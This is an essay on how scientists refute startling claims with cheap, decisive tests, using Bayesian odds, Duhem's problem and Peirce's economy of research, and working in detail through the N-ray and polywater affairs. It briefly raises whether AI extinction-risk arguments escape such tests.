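# Cheap decisive tests: why N-rays, polywater, cold fusion and faster-than-light neutrinos were refuted, and what happens to claims that cannot be tested this way

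## What makes a test cheap and what makes it decisive

Four well-known claims by physicists and chemists would have overturned accepted science if true, but after a burst of attention almost all their colleagues rejected them. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, a new radiation that he said made faint sparks and glowing screens brighter. In the 1960s the Soviet chemists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in very thin tubes took on a denser, more viscous form, later called polywater. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion near room temperature in palladium filled with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a particle detector under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain, reported neutrinos that seemed to have travelled slightly faster than light.

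Most scientists gave up each claim after someone ran a test that was affordable and hard to explain away. This suggests that scientists refute a startling claim when such a test exists and tend to ignore it when none does. That thesis would also cover the argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, which nobody can check with an afternoon's work in a laboratory. The thesis is plausible but could easily be wrong, because the refutations may have taken longer than they seem to have in hindsight, and parts of the AI argument may be testable. Checking it requires defining "ignore", "affordable" and "hard to explain away" carefully.

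### Four fates of a claim

Scientists accept a claim when they use it as a premise in their own work. They refute it when they reject it because of a specific published result or argument that addresses it. They ignore it when they neither accept it nor publish any serious answer. A claim is under study while competent people are testing it or arguing about it in print.

Nobody in a field relies on its refuted claims or its ignored ones. A newcomer who asks why can read and check the paper that refuted a claim, but will find only a general opinion that an ignored claim is not worth the trouble.

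The status of a claim can also change. The Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for claiming that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel prize for it. The philosopher Huw Price thinks that scientists went from refuting cold fusion to ignoring it. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) argues that if scientists rejected it because other laboratories could not repeat the result, then the rejection was provisional, and they should have read later reports of success, which they mostly did not. One can accept this reasoning without believing any of the later reports, because a refutation does not automatically cover evidence that arrives after it.

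### What a test costs

A cheap test is one that many competent people can run soon, with money, equipment and skills they already have. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce judged the testability of hypotheses by "money, time, energy, thought", a phrase he often repeated, according to *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022). For startling claims, it helps to use a slightly different list: money, time, equipment, skill, access to samples or data, and risk to reputation.

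More of one of these resources cannot always make up for a lack of another. Dethier's *How to do things with theory* describes an old test of gravity that shows this. Newton's theory and that of his Dutch rival Christiaan Huygens implied different shapes for the spinning earth. This meant they also predicted different strengths of gravity at different places on its surface, and different lengths for a pendulum that takes one second to swing each way. Anyone could afford the pendulum, which was a weight on a string, but carrying it to distant parts of the globe was expensive, and the early expeditions came back with measurements too scattered to settle the matter. Other tests require waiting. To see whether the sun bends starlight, the astronomers of 1919 had to photograph stars close to the sun, so they had to wait for a total eclipse, which no amount of money could have brought forward.

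A test that is impractical when first proposed can become practical later. The French physicist François Arago described a way to compare the speed of light in water with its speed in air, but nobody could carry it out until Léon Foucault modified the method. Access matters most when one group holds the only material or equipment. Polywater came in minute quantities, and OPERA's result depended on a detector and a neutrino beam that no private sceptic could build. In such cases, the people who made the claim may be able to test it easily while nobody else can, so doubters have to rely on them to check their own work.

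Unlike the other items on the list, reputation depends on what other scientists already think. Price uses the term "reputation trap" for the extreme case, in which studying a claim damages a scientist's standing, so new evidence for it goes unread. The risk is low in the first weeks after an announcement, when everyone is curious, and rises as opinion hardens. An experiment that carries little risk in April can therefore harm a scientist's reputation two years later, even with the same apparatus. The risk also probably depends on the result, since scientists who publish a null result (they looked for the effect and did not find it) have little to fear from colleagues who expected one.

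### What a result is worth

A test can be cheap and still teach nothing. The standard measure of what a result teaches comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a rule that amounts to this:

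posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A test is decisive if its result has a likelihood ratio far above 1 or close to 0.

For a null result, the top of that fraction is the chance that the experiment would miss a real effect. Suppose that two laboratories look for a new kind of radiation and both report seeing none. A fair-minded physicist had given the radiation prior odds of 1 to 99, and neither laboratory's equipment ever raises a false alarm. The first laboratory is unsure how to produce the radiation and would detect it only 10% of the time even if it were real. Its null result has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false,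 a ratio of 0.9, which lowers the odds to 1 to 110 and the probability from 1% to 0.9%. The second laboratory would detect a real effect 98% of the time. Its null result has a ratio of 0.02, which lowers the odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 4,950 and the probability from 1% to about 0.02%.

The decisive test matters more to someone who began as a believer than to the physicist in this example, who hardly needed persuading. If the believer starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the weak null result lowers the probability to 89%, while the strong one lowers it to about 15%. A second strong result, with independent sources of error, would lower it to less than half a percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows that evidence can overcome any finite prior odds if its likelihood ratio is extreme enough. For example, a ratio smaller than 1 to 10,000 is enough to bring a claim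 that someone thinks 100 times as plausible as its rival below 1%.

A startling claim is much harder to establish than to refute. A positive result that is 50 times as probable if the claim is true raises the sceptical physicist's confidence only from 1% to about 34%, and it takes two independent results of that strength to pass 95%. In this sense, extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Quick refutations are also less impressive than they look, because most of the audience was already nearly convinced that the claim was false.

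People can disagree about the prior odds for good reasons. In 2011 Price and a physicist friend bet a dinner on which was less improbable, OPERA's neutrinos or a cold fusion reactor that an Italian engineer was promoting. The friend favoured the neutrinos because respectable scientists had done the work. Price favoured the reactor because it would break no principle as fundamental as the one the neutrinos challenged. A decisive test is valuable partly because people who disagree this much about the odds can agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

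Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, reached a related view, although he did not think that evidence makes theories probable at all. In 1919 he was struck by the risk Einstein had taken. General relativity implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced, and eclipse photographs showing no displacement would have refuted it. The psychologist Alfred Adler, by contrast, could explain any case Popper brought him, as Popper recalled in the lecture *Science* (1957). Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save it. Adler's theory attributed both acts to feelings of inferiority. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we did not know the theory.

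In terms of odds, if a theory fits the murderer and the rescuer equally well, observing either one gives it a likelihood ratio near 1. A risky prediction would give a high ratio if it succeeded and a very low one if it failed. Popper also allowed for degrees of testability, which is consistent with a ratio that can take any value. He notes in a footnote that classical physics also predicts about half of the displacement, if light behaves like a stream of projectiles. Seeing that the stars had moved was therefore enough to distinguish Einstein's theory from one that predicted no movement, but distinguishing it from the classical prediction required measuring how far they had moved. A test is decisive only between particular alternatives, and may rule out one rival theory without helping against another.

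### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had found the weak point in this picture long before Popper wrote. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis alone. *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990) traces this idea to an 1894 article, and Duhem gave it its best-known form in a 1906 book. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist has to add many auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instrument works or the sample is pure. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

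One of his examples concerned polarized light, in which the vibrations keep to one direction. Franz Neumann held that they run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should form light and dark bands where it crosses the incoming beam. His experiment showed no bands, and he declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone who measured brightness by potential energy instead could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's hypothesis.

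The odds rule can show how much damage this does. If there is a 20% chance that the second laboratory's detector was broken and would have shown nothing in any case, the probability of a null result when the radiation is real rises from 0.02 to 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.216. The ratio for the null result goes from 1:50 to roughly 1:5, and the believer who started at 90% ends at 66% instead of 15%. A modest doubt about the equipment, which a motivated believer can always raise, removes most of the force of a very good experiment.

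Physicists can reduce the 20% doubt about the detector by testing it separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes several ways to do this. Experimenters can first point a new spectrometer at hydrogen and check whether it reproduces the gas's well-known lines. They can interfere with the object, for instance by staining a cell, and see whether the microscope image changes as it should. They can also repeat the observation with an instrument that works on different principles, because two unrelated machines are unlikely to produce the same false pattern. These controls do not guarantee a correct result, but if they cut the chance of a broken detector from 20% to 1%, the ratio recovers to about 1 to 34.

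Philosophers disagree about how to describe what the controls achieve. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks the Bayesian account does not solve Duhem's problem because it does not settle which assumption is at fault. In her view, scientists often solve it by examining the auxiliary assumptions separately from the main hypothesis and learning what pattern each kind of error produces. The calculation above partly supports her. It shows how much a 20% doubt weakens a test, but the 20% figure can only be well estimated from knowledge of the instrument.

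Dethier goes further and argues that auxiliary assumptions need not be true. The pendulum measurements relied on the formula *a* = 4π²*l*/*T*², which gives the acceleration due to gravity from the pendulum's length *l* and its period *T*. The formula is strictly false because the width of the swing also affects the period, but the error is negligible for narrow swings, and Huygens told his experimenters to keep them narrow. On this view, an auxiliary assumption is a tool, and the tester has to show only that it works reliably for the job at hand, which is far easier than defending the whole of physics.

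According to *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979), Duhem did not hold that a determined defender can save any hypothesis. Popper thought that such a rescue was always possible, but that it lowered the theory's scientific standing. A rescue also has a practical drawback, because a defender who blames the detector makes a new claim about it, and that claim is often easier to test than the original one.

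### Peirce's economy of research

Because tests differ in cost and decisiveness, scientists have to choose which to run first. Peirce treated this choice as a problem in economics in a short note of 1879. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes the note as an economic model of how scientists select projects, and it may well be the first account of choosing experiments by cost and expected gain. For each line of research, Peirce compared the value of a small improvement in knowledge with the cost of obtaining it, and called the ratio of value to cost the research's "economic urgency". His rule was to work on whatever has the highest urgency. As knowledge of a subject grows more exact, each further improvement costs more and is worth less, so its urgency falls. When it has fallen to the level of the next best project, the scientist should divide the effort between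 them. Peirce applied the method to his own pendulum work, asking how long to swing a reversible pendulum with its heavy end up and how long with its heavy end down.

The first good test of a new claim scores very well by this rule, because almost nothing is known and a little work can change a great deal. Peirce also warned about repetition in the note. He wrote the error of a measurement repeated *n* times as √(*R*² + *ρ*²/*n*), where *ρ* is the accidental error that varies between trials and *R* is the constant error built into the method. More trials shrink only the second term. The same applies to null results. About 37 weak ones, each with a ratio of 0.9, would equal a single result of 1 to 50, but only if the laboratories did not share a mistake. If all 37 prepared their samples in the same wrong way, the later results would add almost nothing.

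In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), Peirce wrote that disproving a single hypothesis fairly often takes the whole life's work of several able people, and that the number of possible hypotheses in physics is sometimes infinite. On his account, most of them will have to wait. A claim that takes a lot of resources to test starts with low priority whether or not it is true, but it can gain priority if knowing the answer would be valuable enough.

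## N-rays: removing the key part without telling the observer

Early in 1903 René Blondlot, a respected professor of physics at the University of Nancy in eastern France, was trying to find out whether X-rays are polarized. His detector was a very small electric spark between two metal points. He expected polarized rays to brighten the spark when it lay in one direction and to have no effect when he turned it through a right angle. He saw just that, and on 2 February he told the French Academy of Sciences that X-rays are polarized. Then he put a quartz prism in the path of the rays, and a spark well to one side of the beam grew brighter, as if the prism had bent the rays towards it. Nobody had managed to bend X-rays with a prism, so Blondlot concluded that he had found a new kind of light. He announced it on 23 March, and in May he named it N-rays, after Nancy.

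### A detector that depended on the eye

*"N" Rays* (Blondlot, 1905) collects the papers that followed, which reported new sources and properties of the rays almost every month. According to them, gas lamps, hot silver and the sun all emitted the rays, which passed through aluminium, wood and black paper but not through wet cigarette paper. Pebbles from a sunny yard absorbed the rays and still gave them off four days later. Hardened steel emitted them indefinitely, and a knife from a tomb more than twelve centuries old emitted them just as a modern one did.

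Blondlot first detected the rays with a spark, then with a tiny gas flame, then with a platinum wire heated to a dull red. The easiest detector was a little calcium sulphide, which glows faintly in the dark after exposure to sunlight. In each case an observer in a dark room judged by eye whether a weak light had become slightly brighter. Blondlot told observers not to look straight at the light but to let their gaze rest vaguely to one side, and to stay passive "under penalty of seeing nothing". Tobacco smoke could hide the effect, and some people never learned to see it.

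Expectation could easily influence such a judgement. The observer usually knew when the rays were on, because he or a colleague had just moved the hand or lead screen that blocked them. The change was close to the limit of human vision and took an uncertain time to appear. Blondlot worried about illusions. When a sunlit brick held near his eyes seemed to brighten a dim strip of paper, he repeated the experiment with the brick in a closed box wrapped in black paper, so that the background would stay the same. But he described nothing that would have kept him from knowing whether the brick was in the box. In his March 1903 paper, he reported removing the prism as a control. The spark became faint again, as he expected, but he knew that the prism was gone.

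Blondlot detected nothing with instruments that did not depend on the eye. He aimed the rays at an electrical heat detector that could register a candle 12 metres away, and it gave no reading. He measured the resistance of the glowing platinum wire while the rays seemed to brighten it, and calculated that the wire had warmed by less than a sixtieth of a degree. A photographic plate exposed directly to the rays for an hour showed no appreciable effect. Blondlot treated these null results as discoveries about the rays, which apparently made things brighter without heating them, but he would have got the same readings if there had been no rays.

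His claims also became harder to contradict, because a light that brightened, dimmed or stayed the same could now fit the theory. On 29 February 1904 he announced a second variety of the rays, which dimmed a faint light instead of brightening it. He also reported that ordinary N-rays brightened a glowing surface for someone looking at it straight on, dimmed it for someone looking from a steep angle, and made no visible difference in between. He warned that an audience watching the experiment would therefore see contradictory effects or none.

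### Support in France

Many scientists, most of them French, reported confirming the rays. The American Physical Society's history column *September 1904* describes some of their claims. Augustin Charpentier, professor of medical physics at Nancy, reported that rabbits, frogs and the human brain, muscles and nerves emitted N-rays, and he hoped doctors could use them to see the outlines of internal organs. Jean Becquerel, whose father Henri had discovered radioactivity, said that a wire could carry them. The Spectator (1907) put the number of original papers on N-rays between 1903 and 1906 at 176, while MIT Libraries' *Year 44* gives a total of nearly 300 articles by 1906.

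Blondlot's measurements looked like strong evidence. In January 1904 he spread the rays out with an aluminium prism and used a narrow phosphorescent strip to find where each component went. He measured their wavelengths with three gratings (plates ruled with fine parallel lines) and checked two of the results by counting interference rings. The gratings gave about 8.1 nanometres for one component and 17.6 for another, and the rings gave 8.5 and 17. He thought his errors were no larger than 4%. These wavelengths were far shorter than those of visible light, although eight months earlier he had thought they were very probably far longer.

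The agreement between the two methods was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both appear to have relied on an observer judging a faint glow, and after the first set of readings the observer knew roughly where to expect the next. In Peirce's terms, the constant error was in the observer, so changing the apparatus did not remove it.

Blondlot used photographs to answer people who distrusted the eye. He reasoned that although N-rays did not mark a photographic plate, a spark brightened by them should mark it more than an ordinary spark. He mounted a plate in a sliding frame so that the spark lit one half at a time. A lead screen wrapped in wet paper moved with the frame and blocked the rays whenever the second half was in position. The operator slid the frame back and forth every five seconds, in time with a metronome, until each half had received perhaps 50 seconds of light. Blondlot repeated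 the experiment about forty times and reported that the half exposed with N-rays came out stronger in all but one case, which he blamed on a badly adjusted spark.

### Failure abroad, and Lummer's explanation

Leading physicists outside France, including Lord Kelvin and William Crookes in Britain and Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany, repeated the experiments and saw nothing. Blondlot and his supporters replied that these physicists' eyes were not sensitive enough. If that might be true, a null result from Berlin is little evidence against N-rays. Its likelihood ratio is not far below 1, like that of the weak laboratory's result in the earlier example.

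In November 1903 Lummer went further than reporting a failure and told the German Physical Society how an observer could see most of what Blondlot described even if no rays were present. The retina has two kinds of light-sensitive cell. Cones detect colour and need fairly bright light, while rods are colour-blind but work in near darkness. The small central area of the retina, which we use to look directly at something, contains only cones. In a dark room, a faint patch of light therefore looks brighter from the corner of the eye than when we stare at it.

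Suppose that an experimenter blocks the supposed rays with his hand. The observer looks straight at the patch to catch the change, so the rods no longer contribute, and the patch dims, turns reddish and loses its sharp edges. When the hand moves away, the observer relaxes, his gaze drifts, and after a moment the patch brightens again. Blondlot had described the same dimming, loss of outline and delay, and a reddish tint in one experiment. Lummer demonstrated such changes to a large audience and predicted that anyone who kept staring at the patch would see no change. Rubens had observed in this way, with a powerful lamp as the source, and had seen none.

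Lummer admitted that night vision could not explain why some materials seemed to let the rays through and others to stop them, and he did not yet deny that the rays existed. Observers probably reported this difference because they knew which material was in the way. Blondlot told people to look to one side of the light, and Lummer agreed that this was how to see the effect. Both theories predicted the same reports, so further observations by people who knew whether the rays were on could hardly distinguish between them.

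### Wood's three hours in Nancy

Robert Wood, an optics expert at Johns Hopkins University, had also tried and failed to detect the rays. He enjoyed practical jokes and had exposed fraudulent spirit mediums. According to Penny (1991), in *The Blondlot Bombshell*, several physicists who had failed to find the rays got together at the 1904 meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science and chose Wood to visit Nancy. Hines (1996), in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, instead writes that the journal *Nature* sent him. Wood dated his report 22 September 1904, and *Nature* printed it on 29 September, eighteen months and six days after Blondlot announced his new light. Wood named neither Blondlot nor Nancy, but everyone in the field knew whom he meant.

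Wood's hosts first showed him the spark, which N-rays from an aluminium lens were supposed to brighten unless a hand blocked them. Wood saw no change, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then proposed that they watch the screen and call out when he moved his hand into the beam. If the rays were real and his hosts could see them as clearly as they said, their calls would have followed his hand, perhaps with a short delay. They got none right, and they called the screen alternately bright and dark while his hand stayed still in the beam, which a delay could not explain.

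Wood's hosts next demonstrated the spectrum. A beam passed through a slit about 3 millimetres wide to the aluminium prism, and a phosphorescent line about half a millimetre wide moved across the far side to find the bright and dark places. His hosts said that moving the line less than a tenth of a millimetre changed its brightness. This puzzled Wood, with good reason. Without a lens to focus it, each component of a beam that wide should leave the prism as a band of about the same width, so neighbouring bands would overlap and the brightness would change gradually over millimetres. The width of the phosphorescent line would also blur any finer detail. His hosts replied that this sensitivity was one of the astounding and inexplicable properties of the rays.

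Wood then removed the prism in the dark, and his hosts still found the bright and dark places in the same positions. This test became famous, although he described it in only half a sentence. If the rays had been real, they would have gone straight on without the prism, and his hosts would have found nothing where they had been reading a spectrum. Blondlot had said that some materials store N-rays and release them later, but this could not explain the result, since he used aluminium prisms precisely because aluminium did not store the rays.

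In a simpler test, Wood set the prism with its thin edge to the left or the right and asked which way it pointed. Anyone who could see the bent rays could have worked this out from where they fell. Blondlot and his assistant were wrong in all three trials. If people who really saw the rays would be right 95% of the time, they would be wrong three times running about once in 8,000 attempts. Guessers would be wrong three times running once in eight, so the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 to 1 in favour of guessing. Three correct answers would have favoured the rays by only about 7 to 1, because guessers also get three right once in eight attempts.

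His hosts said they were tired. If we allow a 20% chance that fatigue had reduced them to guessing, the ratio weakens to about 1 to 5, as it did with the possibly broken detector. But fatigue does not explain the test with the missing prism. An observer with tired or insensitive eyes may miss a real spectrum, but would not see one in its usual place when the apparatus cannot produce it.

The last experiments used a steel file, which supposedly made luminous spots look sharper and helped people see a dimly lit clock. Wood held the file behind his back and moved his arm towards and away from the spots, and his colleague described the usual changes. This test is weaker than the others because Charpentier had said that muscles also emit N-rays, so a believer could have attributed the changes to Wood's arm. For the clock experiment, Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same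 size and shape. His colleague could still see the clock hands when Wood held this substitute in front of his face, although in Blondlot's theory wood gives off N-rays only when bent or compressed. A believer could again have attributed the effect to the hand, but that would have cast doubt on every earlier experiment with a hand-held file.

Wood was not convinced by the photographs either. He estimated that the spark's brightness varied by 25%, and he pointed out that the person sliding the plate knew which half was meant to come out stronger. Holding one side half a second longer in each five-second exposure would give it 10% more light. For a better test, he suggested sealing wet paper between two thin sheets of aluminium and dry paper between two others, so that one screen blocked the rays and the other let them through. One person would choose the screens and keep a record, and another,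 who did not know the choice, would expose a dozen or more plates. If the first person chose by tossing a coin, someone guessing from the finished plates would sort twelve correctly only once in 4,096 attempts. Wood thought a day would be enough for the test.

All Wood's successful tests used blinding, which means keeping the observer from knowing what result to expect. Blinding was easy here because it used Blondlot's own apparatus and needed only a second person and a dark room. It was decisive because it tested the people who said they could see the rays, so nobody could blame the failure on a foreigner's eyes or a badly copied instrument. The only difficult part was getting access, since Blondlot had to let a sceptic in and show him the experiments. His supporters in Nancy already had that access, and any of them could have quietly removed the prism once the experiments used one. The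 eighteen-month delay therefore came mostly from the time it took someone to think of the test and get into the room, rather than from the difficulty of carrying it out.

### The end of N-rays in France

The French journal *Revue scientifique* printed a translation of Wood's letter on 22 October 1904 and opened an inquiry among French scientists. Penny thinks the letter destroyed most of the support for N-rays outside France, and that French support declined as physicists there tried experiments like those Wood had suggested and found nothing. Blondlot made his own experiments more precise and kept reporting success. During 1905 he and his supporters argued that criticisms like Wood's only cast doubt on the observer's sensitivity.

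That year a French journal proposed to settle the matter with a test in which Blondlot would have to identify which sealed boxes contained a source of the rays without opening them. In 1906 he refused to take part in such "a simplistic experiment" and left everyone to form their own opinion. The affair therefore lasted about three years in France from the first announcement. According to APS, almost everyone gave up on the rays within months of Wood's letter. That is roughly right for new supporting evidence, since the historian Mary Jo Nye, quoted by Hines, found that the French Academy received only one more confirming account in the following years.

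In her 1980 study of the affair, Nye also questions the idea that Blondlot and his colleagues had lost their reason. The phrase "pathological science", which the American chemist Irving Langmuir later applied to N-rays, might suggest that they had. Nye explains their behaviour by ordinary ambitions and loyalty to colleagues, university and country. Nancy was a close scientific community, and Blondlot's papers support her explanation. Charpentier suggested that he test compressed materials, and Ernest Bichat, another Nancy physicist, studied which metals the rays could pass through. When colleagues share a detector and a way of observing, their confirmations are not independent.

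### Whether the case needs the prism

Later accounts of the prism test add details that are not in Wood's 1904 letter. MIT Libraries say that Wood put the missing part in his pocket. In a version that Tes' *Historic Blunders* retells, Blondlot's assistant later becomes suspicious, wrongly thinks that Wood has taken the prism again, and announces that the rays have vanished, which would have been a useful control. Another story says that the disgraced Blondlot went mad or killed himself. The Skeptic's Dictionary rejects both claims, and Blondlot lived until 1930.

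The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore raised a more serious difficulty in *The Theatre of the Blind* (1993): Wood is the main witness to his own trick. Wood went to Nancy doubtful, worked in the dark and published a report that nobody could check. Scientists accepted his word for what he did, though they would not accept Blondlot's for what he saw. Setting aside only the prism test does not answer this objection, because the tests with the hand, the three guesses and the piece of wood also rest on Wood's testimony.

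The evidence against N-rays is enough to reject them even without Wood's report from Nancy. Blondlot himself had found that the rays affected no heat detector and left no direct mark on a photographic plate. Capable physicists in several countries had failed to see them, and Lummer had given an explanation that anyone with a dark room could test. The argument about the width of the beam depends only on the dimensions of the apparatus, and French physicists later got null results of their own. Many physicists outside France had probably rejected N-rays before Wood's visit. Without his report, though, the case would be slower and less tidy because it would include no blind test of Blondlot's own eyes, and he turned down the one that the French journal offered him.

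## Polywater: finding out what the sample was made of

Polywater was a real liquid, unlike Blondlot's rays, which existed only in the reports of people who thought they saw them. Anyone with a microscope and some fine glass tubes could collect a little and see that it did not behave like water, so nobody could refute the claim by repeating the experiment and finding nothing. The dispute was about what the liquid contained. Chemists normally settle such questions by analysing a sample, but for years they had very little to analyse.

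### Deryagin's anomalous water

Fedyakin, who worked at an institute in the provincial town of Kostroma, sealed pure liquids in glass capillaries (very fine tubes) about 0.003 millimetres wide. According to *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* (Penny, 1990), over a month some of the tubes developed a separate column of liquid, about 1.5 millimetres long and denser than the original. Fedyakin published the finding in 1962. Deryagin, who ran a well-known laboratory in Moscow, began working with him and gradually took over the research.

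Deryagin's group cut the wait from a month to a few hours. They left fine quartz tubes open in humid air, or in a partial vacuum above a salt solution, which kept the vapour just below saturation. Ordinary water should hardly condense in these conditions, yet columns of liquid grew in the tubes. The liquid turned into a glassy solid between −30 and −40°C and boiled at about 250°C. It was up to 15 times as viscous as water and up to 40% denser.

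A chemist would expect most of these properties in a strong solution too. Dissolved material lowers a liquid's freezing point, raises its boiling point and usually makes it denser. It also lets the liquid draw water out of air that is not saturated, which is why salt cakes in a damp kitchen. Measuring another such property had a likelihood ratio near 1, because a new form of water and contaminated ordinary water would give much the same reading. The readings also varied widely between samples, with densities from 1.01 to 1.4 grams per cubic centimetre. A pure substance has one density at a given temperature, while a solution's density depends on how much is dissolved in it. Deryagin could explain the variation too, since he thought his samples were mixtures of the new water and ordinary water.

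His case therefore depended on the auxiliary assumption that nothing else could have got into the tubes. He had good reasons for it. The liquid had condensed from vapour, and water leaves its salts behind when it evaporates. Quartz barely dissolves in water. The liquid also kept its odd properties when distilled, which a salt solution would not do. When his group passed the vapour through a zone heated to 700°C, they got ordinary water back.

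In 1965 his group reported that acetone, methanol and acetic acid also turned anomalous in the tubes, which should have worried him more. The forces between acetone molecules are quite different from those between water molecules, so it would be odd for both to have an undiscovered second form. But all these liquids had touched the same kind of tube. Manning, Adams and colleagues (1972) point out in *Polywater*, a Canadian government report, that the Soviet group had not ruled out impurities in these liquids because it had not tried to analyse them.

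### The *Science* paper of June 1969

Western chemists heard about the work when Deryagin spoke at Nottingham in 1966, but few took much interest. Brian Pethica's group at the British company Unilever repeated the experiments and confirmed some of the results in *Nature* in April 1969. Pethica warned that nobody would know whether the liquid was a new form of water or an impure solution until someone made more of it.

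On 27 June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, a spectroscopist at the University of Maryland, published a much bolder paper in *Science* with three colleagues, including Robert Stromberg of the National Bureau of Standards. Each kind of chemical bond absorbs infrared light at the frequencies at which it vibrates, so a compound's infrared spectrum identifies it rather like a fingerprint. A Raman spectrum gives similar information from the way a sample scatters laser light. Lippincott had one of the two instruments in the world that could take an infrared spectrum of such a small sample.

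Polywater's infrared spectrum had its main bands at 1,595, 1,410 and 1,360 cm⁻¹ and lacked some of the bands of ordinary water. It matched none of about 100,000 spectra on file, according to Slate (2013). Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O* reports that two methods of elemental analysis found no impurities, and a third found no significant silicon and only traces of sodium.

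The team concluded that the liquid was a polymer, a large molecule built from many H₂O units, and named it polywater. Its spectrum resembled those of compounds in which a hydrogen atom sits midway between two other atoms and binds strongly to both. In ordinary water, each hydrogen belongs to one oxygen and is only weakly attracted to the next. Lippincott's group proposed that in polywater each hydrogen sat midway between two oxygens, in bonds of 60 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 4 for the weak attraction in ordinary water. The oxygens would be 0.23 nanometres apart instead of 0.28 and form either flat sheets of hexagons or branching chains.

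The search of the spectrum files was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a mixture of several ordinary compounds need not match any one of them. The inference therefore depended on the contamination checks, which had found no impurities in minute samples. If those checks had an even chance of missing the impurities in a contaminated sample, a clean result would be only twice as likely with real polywater as with a contaminated sample. That is far too little evidence to support a new kind of chemical bond in a compound as thoroughly studied as water.

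Some chemists saw the problem at once. Two groups trying to make the liquid told Physics Today that nobody seemed to have used a capillary for more than one sample, which suggested that something from the glass was getting into the water. Lippincott replied that new tubes were merely convenient and that he saw no reason why a tube could not be reused.

### Why analysis was expensive

Fedyakin's column of liquid was 1.5 millimetres long and 0.003 millimetres wide, so it would have weighed about a hundredth of a microgram. Later workers used wider tubes and more of them, but Time reported in December 1969 that all the polywater made in the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain would fill little more than a thimble. A chemist could easily measure properties such as the freezing point by watching a single column through a microscope while cooling it. Finding out which elements the liquid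 contained was much harder. Manning and colleagues concluded that it was ordinary water with about 0.1% of solid material in it, and that anyone with a microgram of it would have had to detect roughly a ten-billionth of a gram of silicon. They thought the affair lasted so long largely because chemists lacked accurate methods for analysing such small samples.

Chemists overcame the shortage in two ways. Some used new instruments that needed very little material. Electron spectroscopy for chemical analysis, for example, shines X-rays on a surface and identifies the elements there from the energies of the electrons the X-rays knock out. Others found ways to make more of the liquid. Manning's group gave up on collecting it from capillary tubes and instead passed water vapour through porous glass, whose many tiny pores served as capillaries. This gave them enough to evaporate, weigh and test by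 half a dozen methods.

Technical difficulty was not the only obstacle. Critics in the Soviet Union had challenged Deryagin to let outsiders examine his samples, and he gave 25 of them to another institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* says the analysts found heavy contamination with organic compounds, including fats of a kind that occur in human sweat. Penny dates this analysis to 1968, the year before the *Science* paper. If that is right, chemists had run a very good test on Deryagin's own samples before most Western scientists had heard of polywater. The results appeared in a Russian magazine, and Americans seem to have taken no notice until 1970.

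### Char, salt and a handball shirt

Denis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Laboratories, and the physicist Sergio Porto made some polywater and tried to repeat the Raman measurements. Each time, the laser burned the sample to a black char. Pure water cannot char, however its molecules are arranged, because it contains no carbon. Rousseau and Porto analysed their samples and found potassium, calcium, chlorine and a great deal of sodium, which made up between 20% and 60% of the material. They published the results in *Science* on 27 March 1970. Lippincott had taken his Raman spectra with the liquid still inside the quartz tubes, and he and his British colleagues had assigned a strong band to the new water. Rousseau and Porto attributed that band to the quartz tube.

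Deryagin dismissed such findings when he met his critics that year at a symposium at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. He said that other people's samples were dirty and that he could not answer for bad work done elsewhere. Blondlot had given the physicists in Berlin much the same answer. Deryagin's objection had some merit, because an analysis of American polywater does not show what is in Russian samples. By contrast, Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) reports that Lippincott admitted to trouble with impurities and to difficulty in repeating his own results, and that Stromberg said the new evidence cast serious doubt on the polymer.

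Rousseau also described a test at Lehigh that did not depend on identifying the impurities. A chemical bond vibrates like two weights joined by a spring, and heavier weights vibrate more slowly. If polywater is made from heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have twice the usual mass, any infrared band that comes from the motion of hydrogen should move to a much lower frequency. The band at 1,595 should have moved to about 1,150. Rousseau did not see this shift, so the bands did not come from water molecules in any arrangement. Another laboratory later got the same result.

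The heavy-water test may have been the best of all. Heavy water was easy to buy, and the test needed no more polywater than the original spectrum had. Lippincott's team could probably have run it in 1969, before proposing a structure. As with Wood's blind tests, the delay was partly because nobody thought of it, or because nobody with the right instrument wanted to run it.

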